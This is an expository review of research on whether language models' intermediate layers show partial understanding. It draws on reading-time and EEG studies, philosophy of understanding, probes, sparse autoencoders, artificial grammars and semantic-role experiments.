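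The result also depends on which texts people read. The pooled figure weights every word equally, and two of the corpora, a novel and a set of newspaper articles, supply 72% of the words. D improved predictions by 0.51 millinats on the articles and 0.55 on Natural Stories, but only 0.08 on the novel, and it worsened them by 1.30 on the UCL eye-tracking data. Without the articles and Natural Stories, the gain is 0.06 (p = 0.16). When Riccio and Maturo treated the corpora as a sample from all the texts they might have used, the average gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56 (p = 0.37). Adding D might therefore not improve predictions in a new corpus.

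Part of that uncertainty comes from the test. Adding two variables that contain no information makes predictions on held-out words slightly worse, because the variables fit noise in the training data, especially in a small corpus. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the readings from all layers except the last in five different orders and recomputed D. The pooled gain disappeared (−0.016). The real D did better than the shuffled one in seven of the eight corpora, by an average of 0.23 millinats when they again treated the corpora as a sample (p = 0.016). The order of the layers therefore seems to contain some information about reading times, though often too little to offset the error that two more variables add.

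The second control, as with probes, was to repeat the test on untrained networks. Four of them together gave a gain of −0.03 millinats, compared with 0.22 for trained models. But the researchers had to use the logit lens, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models. With the logit lens, almost all of the trained models' gain comes from the first step after the embedding, and leaving out the embedding reduces the gain to 0.01 (p = 0.39). The control therefore provides little evidence about the rest of the layers, where most of the tuned-lens effect occurs. The tuned lens may also be unreliable here, since a later version of the paper that introduced it describes the published lenses as severely undertrained.

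Correlations between the layerwise measures make the result harder to interpret. The late-resolving word in the example also has a higher average surprisal across the layers. For any word whose surprisal only falls from layer to layer, that average and the first and last values determine D. Adding the average surprisal instead of D improved predictions by 0.14 millinats. Adding D as well improved them by another 0.10, which was not significant (p = 0.067). A functional regression, which can weight every layer separately, found no significant information beyond D in the pooled data.

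Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations. Readers may spend longer on words that take more computation to predict, which would support the analogy between layers and stages of reading. Or human expectations may resemble a blend of the predictions at different layers. Surprisal at the middle layers would then help to estimate what readers expect, even without any match in timing. The success of the average makes the second explanation at least as plausible. The depth at which the model's top prediction becomes final, a measure similar to Hu and colleagues' time to decision, did not predict reading times at all, which also counts against a simple match in timing.

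Among equally surprising words, those that resolve late tend to be shorter and more common. In the newspaper articles, they were often words that begin a phrase, such as "and", "in" and "to". This can be true even though Gupta and colleagues found that function words tend to become the top prediction early. The lens favours common words in the early layers, so a common word may start with fairly low surprisal, and less of the change in its surprisal would then happen in those layers. Riccio and Maturo suggest that in these cases the wider context, rather than the nearby words, determines which word comes next, so readers may slow down where a sentence could continue in several ways.

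### Brain recordings

Brain recordings can be compared with a layer's whole vector instead of a single probability. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), brain activity matched the intermediate layers best in all three language models tested. While people listened, the match in the primary auditory cortex rose again near the output layers, so even a region that handles basic sound doesn't simply correspond to the lowest layers. We would also expect a peak in the middle if the layers didn't follow the timing of human processing, since middle layers are often the most useful for other tasks.

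In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) used scalp electrodes to record one person for about 51 hours as they read stories and articles shown one word at a time. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a decoder to match half a second of the recording with that layer's vector for the word on screen. They measured how often the right word was among the top ten candidates from the same passage. This rate was 11.8 percentage points above chance at layer 1 and 7.6 points above chance at the last layer.

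To measure information about the passage, they replaced each of the decoder's predictions with its prediction for another word from the same stretch of text. The decoder's remaining ability to pick the right word from a mixture of passages rose with depth, from 1.0 to 7.2 points. Comparisons between recording sessions showed that most of this signal depended on the text rather than on peculiarities of a session, such as electrode position.

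This fits the earlier finding that a word's identity is easiest to read from the early layers, while later layers contain more of its context. But every layer's decoder received the same half second of brain activity, so the study shows that the recording contains both kinds of information, but not that the brain processes them in the same order as the model.

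## Does partial understanding show up as an intermediate state?

A layer could match a reader's brain activity closely without partly understanding anything, so we can't answer this question just by comparing layers with human timing. We first need to know what partial understanding is, and then what it would look like inside a model.

### Understanding in degrees

Many philosophers treat understanding as a grasp of connections. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. For example, someone may know that a house burned down and that its wiring was faulty without realising that the wiring caused the fire. In *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, Elgin (1999) focuses on how a person's commitments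 fit together into a system whose parts support each other. She therefore finds it slightly silly to list facts that every fourth grader should know.

Grasping a connection also means being able to use it. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict the effect of changing one part. Stephen Grimm compares this to a map of what depends on what, with values that can vary. If Z affects S and S affects X, a person who understands the system can work out how a change in Z affects X. We can test a model for something similar with activation patching, where we change one variable and see what follows.

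Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, argues that understanding varies along three dimensions: how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. How much of this she needs to count as understanding depends on the context. Kelp, in *Understanding Phenomena*, instead measures understanding by how close it comes to maximally comprehensive and well-connected knowledge. Baumberger doubts that the maximum is the same kind of thing for every subject. On either view, a single number is a poor summary, since two students can each grasp a different half of the connections in a proof. It's also hard to say what it would mean for layer 20 to be justified, but we can look at which connections a layer contains and whether the rest of the model can use them.

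Psycholinguists have found partial understanding in ordinary readers. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. But people often answer yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, according to research cited in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024). A reader may know who smiled and still be wrong about who fed whom. Psycholinguists call such interpretations "good enough" because they serve most purposes even though they don't fully fit the sentence. Readers hold them after finishing the sentence, so this partial understanding isn't an intermediate step toward a complete one.

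### Four hypotheses

A model that answers a question wrongly after seeming to understand part of a text could have gone wrong in at least four ways:

| Hypothesis | What the middle layers should contain | What interventions should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model used a word too soon | The right connection, but only above the layers where later tokens need it | Copying the word's vector from a higher layer into a lower one corrects the answer |
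| The model holds several readings at once | Signals for two or more readings at the same token | Strengthening one signal moves the answer towards that reading |
| A shallow mechanism competes with a deeper one | The right result and the result of a shortcut | Disabling the shortcut corrects the answer, while copying vectors from higher layers may not |
| The model never learned the connection | No sign of the connection at any layer | No vector from the same run helps, but stating the connection in the prompt does |

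The back-patching results for ambiguous words suggest that models make some errors by using a word too soon, but they don't show how many. Testing the other three hypotheses requires different evidence.

Hanna and Mueller looked for several readings in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma is likely if the bill is what he signed, while "was" is likely if "the bill" starts the main clause. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that rewrite a vector x as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuild x from the list:

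f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

rebuilt x = W_d f + b_d

People can often name what a feature responds to. Many features in Pythia's lower layers responded to a single word, such as "the", and some of these affected which reading Pythia preferred, although the word has no bearing on the choice. In the upper layers, some features responded to subjects, others to objects or the ends of clauses. When Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features up and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause signal back to "signed", Pythia switched from preferring the comma to preferring "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

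Without any intervention, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. At least some sentences must therefore have activated features for both readings, because if each sentence had activated only one reading's features, the two averages could not add up to more than 100%.

This supports the hypothesis of several readings, but it doesn't yet show partial understanding. The sentence is ambiguous after "the bill", so a reader who keeps both readings available has understood all there is to understand so far. Her understanding would be partial only if she still kept both after "was" had ruled one out.

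Hanna and Mueller also asked Gemma questions about complete sentences. It answered 83% correctly for one construction and 71% for another, where guessing would get 50%. But the features that influenced these answers hardly overlapped with those that had determined its reading partway through the sentence (0% and 0.2%), and changing the earlier features made little difference to the answers. Many of the influential features simply promoted "Yes", and some of these responded to phrases such as "Certainly". The reading that a researcher finds partway through a sentence may therefore have little to do with what the model later answers about it.

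These features don't give a complete account of either model. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, Pythia's scored 0.20 for one construction and 3.48 for the other. The results may also depend on the tool. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared 50 garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", with controls. The similarities between a sentence's phrases differed sharply between the two groups when measured with sparse autoencoders, but hardly differed in the part of the vector that another tool predicts from earlier tokens.

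The best example of competing mechanisms comes from logical arguments. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe research that found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) for an argument's logical form. Other mechanisms, which respond to the argument's content, can outweigh it. Models are less likely to accept "Some apples are institutions" as following from absurd premises than "All apples are fruits" as following from sensible ones. These arguments also differ in form, and the first is valid only if apples exist, so a cleaner comparison would change only the nouns. If the explanation is right, the model computes the correct result but loses it before the output, and more time wouldn't help.

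A connection that the model never learned is harder to demonstrate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a psychological test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the label had misled the person. Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to a failure to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Stating this in the prompt fixed many of them.

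However, stating a connection would also help a model that had learned it but failed to apply it. Asking the model directly whether people can see into transparent bags would help tell these explanations apart. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so newer ones may not make the mistake. If the connection was missing, this is the clearest case of partial understanding among the four. The understanding would stay partial through every layer, because no later layer could supply the connection.

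### Why a smooth curve can mislead

Probe accuracy often rises smoothly with depth, so it's tempting to conclude that a model understands each sentence a little at layer 5 and better at layer 10. But suppose a 12-layer model processes ten sentences, and each one switches from misread to understood in a single step. The first switches at layer 1, the second at layer 2, and so on up to layer 10. Let u(i, l) be 1 if the model understands sentence i after layer l, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

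average(l) = (1/10) · Σ u(i, l), summed over the ten sentences

The average rises in a straight line, from 10% after layer 1 to 50% after layer 5 and 100% after layer 10, even though no sentence is ever half understood. It measures only the share of sentences that have switched by each layer.

Ten sentences that all improved gradually together could produce exactly the same curve. The spread between sentences tells the two cases apart:

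| | After layer 2 | After layer 5 | After layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average in both cases | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation, sudden switches | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation, gradual improvement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real measurements are noisy, so it would be better to plot each sentence separately, or to align the curves at each sentence's switching point before averaging. Both methods require a graded score, such as the difference between two answers' scores, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

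A graded score can mislead in the opposite way, by making a steady change look like a switch. Suppose the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's rises by 1 at every layer, from −5 to 5. The right answer's probability rises from 12% to 88% over the four layers in the middle, but by only 11 percentage points over the three layers before them.

The few sentences that researchers have followed individually suggest that both patterns occur. The label for "toronto" in Tenney and colleagues' example changed over several layers, while the description of "spring" in Lepori and colleagues' test changed between one reading and the next.

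### Probe confidence is not a degree of understanding

A probe's intermediate probability for a single sentence may reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than partial understanding in the model. If a well-calibrated probe gives the river sense of "bank" a probability of 70%, about 70% of the vectors with that score come from river sentences. The model may have fully settled on one sense in every case, and the probe may be unable to tell which.

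The probability also depends on how the probe was trained. Doubling the probe's weights and constants turns 70% into 84% without changing any of its decisions or the model. Beckmann and Queloz make a related point about features. If a property comes in degrees, as loudness does, a stronger activation may mean more of it. For something like the Golden Gate Bridge, a stronger activation more plausibly means that the text gives more evidence of the bridge or makes it more prominent.

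A bigger problem is that a probe's confidence concerns one label, while understanding a sentence involves several connections. In the sentence about the boy and the chicken, one probe could assign high confidence to the right answer about who smiled, while another assigned high confidence to the wrong answer about who did the feeding. Averaging their results would suggest that the model half understands the sentence, and would hide which connection was wrong.

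It would be more useful to record, for each sentence and layer, which connections a probe can find and which ones affect the answer when patched. Suppose we patch the vectors from each layer into a run where the model answers questions about the sentence. If partial understanding is an intermediate state, vectors from some layers should lead to the right answer about who smiled but the wrong one about who fed whom. If the model works out the whole sentence at once, both answers should become right at the same layer.

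Gurnee and colleagues came close to this when they swapped France for China and asked several questions about the result. But their overall success rate could mean that each swap carried over some of the new concept's connections, or that some swaps carried over all of them and others none.

### A language with known levels

In an artificial language, a researcher can list every connection needed to understand a sentence, which nobody can do for a sentence in ordinary language. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences from a grammar with three levels of rules. Each sentence starts as one of eight symbols. At each level, a rule replaces every symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so the finished sentence has 8 to 27 words, drawn from a vocabulary of eight. The model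 receives every word except the last, which it has to predict.

A reader who knows only the lowest level of rules can narrow down the last word from the words just before it. Each further level makes more distant words useful, so Parley could calculate the best possible prediction for a reader who knows only some of the levels.

In the simpler version, every symbol splits into three, so all sentences have the same structure. Parley trained three-layer transformers on this version and applied linear probes at the last position. The probes could read the best prediction possible from knowing one level of the grammar's rules after the first layer, two levels after the second and all three after the third. This is the closest match between depth and degree of understanding in the work covered so far. We can also say exactly which rules the prediction after two layers leaves out.

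The match disappears when symbols can split into either two or three, which allows 1,872 different sentence structures. Three words may now form a group, or the last two may form a pair that just happens to follow the other word. If v is the number of words in the vocabulary and f the share of possible combinations that the grammar allows, a reader who relies on the last few words has an average surprisal of about

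fixed structure: ln(v · f)

varying structure: ln(v · f) + (1 − f) · ln 2

Parley used v = 8 and f = 1/4. With a fixed structure, the uncertainty is like choosing between 2 equally likely words, and with a varying structure, it is like choosing among about 3.4.

When sentence structure varies, the best possible method is the inside–outside algorithm. The inside pass works up from the words and calculates how likely a given symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out groupings that fit only locally, and ends with a probability for each possible last word.

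Transformers trained on varying structures showed a similar division. By around the middle of the 6- and 12-layer models, probes could identify the most abstract symbol tested. Prediction of the last word then improved gradually through the second half. Models with three layers never reached the best possible score, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for much longer. The test used only sentences in which every symbol splits into three. These make up about one in 8,000 of the sentences with varying structures, so the larger models had learned more than a set of familiar structures.

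Halfway through these models, a probe for the abstract symbol would suggest that processing is nearly complete, while a probe for the last word would suggest that much remains. How much the model has understood at that layer therefore depends on which connections we ask about.

The study used probes without patching, so it doesn't show that the later layers use the abstract symbol. Its curves are also averages, so the gradual improvement could come from sudden improvements at different layers for different sentences. Because the grammar is artificial, a researcher could check this by comparing, for each sentence, the probe's probabilities after the second layer with the exact probabilities for a reader who knows two levels of rules.

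### Who did what to whom

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested whether they had learned to identify who did what to whom. For a sentence about a dog walking in a park, the model might have to select the words that answer "Who took a walk?". The F1 score measures how well the selected words overlap with the correct ones.

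In the frozen condition, the layers kept the weights they had learned from predicting text, and further training changed only the token embeddings and the part that selects the answer. The baseline was trained the same way, but its layers were frozen at random initial weights. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights.

| Size of the layers | Random layers, F1 (%) | Frozen layers, F1 (%) | Full fine-tuning, F1 (%) |
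| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million parameters | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

They measure how much of the ability comes from predicting text as

(frozen − random) / (fine-tuned − random)

The share is 0.60 for the smallest model and 0.47 for the largest. It falls because fine-tuning adds more in larger models, not because their frozen layers do worse. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that learning to predict text produces part of the ability.

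A model may get an F1 score of 45% by selecting exactly the right words for some questions and entirely wrong ones for others, or by selecting only some of the right words, so the score doesn't show that the model half understands each sentence. The gain from fine-tuning is ambiguous too, because fine-tuning could teach the model new connections or make existing ones easier to read.

Training the embeddings could also have helped the frozen models adapt to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore distinguish information that a probe can decode from information that the layers learned by predicting text. When they probed the layers before any training on the task, F1 was between 10% and 26%. These probes used only 500 examples, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. A stricter version of the main test trained only the embedding of the marker between question and sentence,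 and the advantage over random layers was still significant in the two largest models.

They also disabled neurons that responded selectively to the agent (the one who performs the action) and then fine-tuned the models. The F1 for agents fell by 2 to 3 points in the two smallest models but rose by 14 in the largest. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, but disabling such neurons also did less harm in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models than in smaller ones. Neurons can apparently carry information about a role and still make it harder for the model to identify that role.

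### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose asking what kind of connection each of a model's mechanisms captures. They distinguish three tiers.

Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

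State-of-the-world understanding involves connections between concepts that are true but could have been otherwise, and it can involve tracking changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could recover the state of nearly every square from its vectors. When researchers edited the encoded board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board.

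Principled understanding captures a rule behind many separate facts. Researchers trained a transformer with one layer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples, and only after about 10,000 passes through them did it start to get new sums right. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and to score each possible answer c to a + b roughly as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over five values of k

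The score is highest when c is correct. With k = 1 alone, the answers next to the correct one would reach 99.8% of the highest score. Larger values of k separate neighbouring answers better but also give high scores to some wrong answers further away. When the scores for all five values of k are added together, the correct answer scores clearly higher than any other.

The arithmetic model reached the highest tier with only one layer, so these tiers don't correspond to layers. Its intermediate state was a stage of training in which it contained both memorised sums and the general method. Researchers could measure each by disabling the other.

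Beckmann and Queloz argue that finished models also contain such mixtures. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of around 92 with a separate calculation of the last digit. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise. A model could then partly understand a task if it has the right mechanism but that mechanism determines only some of its answers. People use shortcuts too, though Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding them and looking for a simpler explanation.

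The arithmetic model learned a general method from examples alone. This supports Keller and Eisenmann, who argue that sceptics misunderstand optimisation when they claim that predicting the next word is too simple a goal to produce understanding and that memorised patterns explain what models do. The result doesn't show how often large models learn general methods.

A more specific objection is that decoding something from a system doesn't show that the system understands it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model. A suitable classifier could detect jet streams in its state, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They give three reasons to think Othello-GPT is different: linear probes can decode the board, the probes' directions are arranged somewhat like the board, and editing the encoded board changes the model's moves.

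The first two reasons are fairly weak. A linear probe can find information that the model never uses, and a weaker version of the board-like arrangement appeared even with random projections of the moves. The third is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because changing the jet stream in a climate model would also change the weather it predicts.

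Beckmann and Queloz seem to give a better answer elsewhere in the paper. On some philosophical accounts, a state represents something if it has the function of doing so, and training can give it that function by selecting for its effects. Othello-GPT's training rewarded legal moves, which depend on the board, so the board state it encodes can have the function of tracking the real one and can also misrepresent it.

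This answer also affects what counts as partial. Training shapes the state after layer 20 for use by the rest of the model, so the state may not need to contain a complete interpretation. If it contains only a clue to the meaning of "bank", and later layers work out the meaning before it is needed, the state has fully served its function. The state falls short only if a later token or layer needs a connection that it doesn't yet contain.
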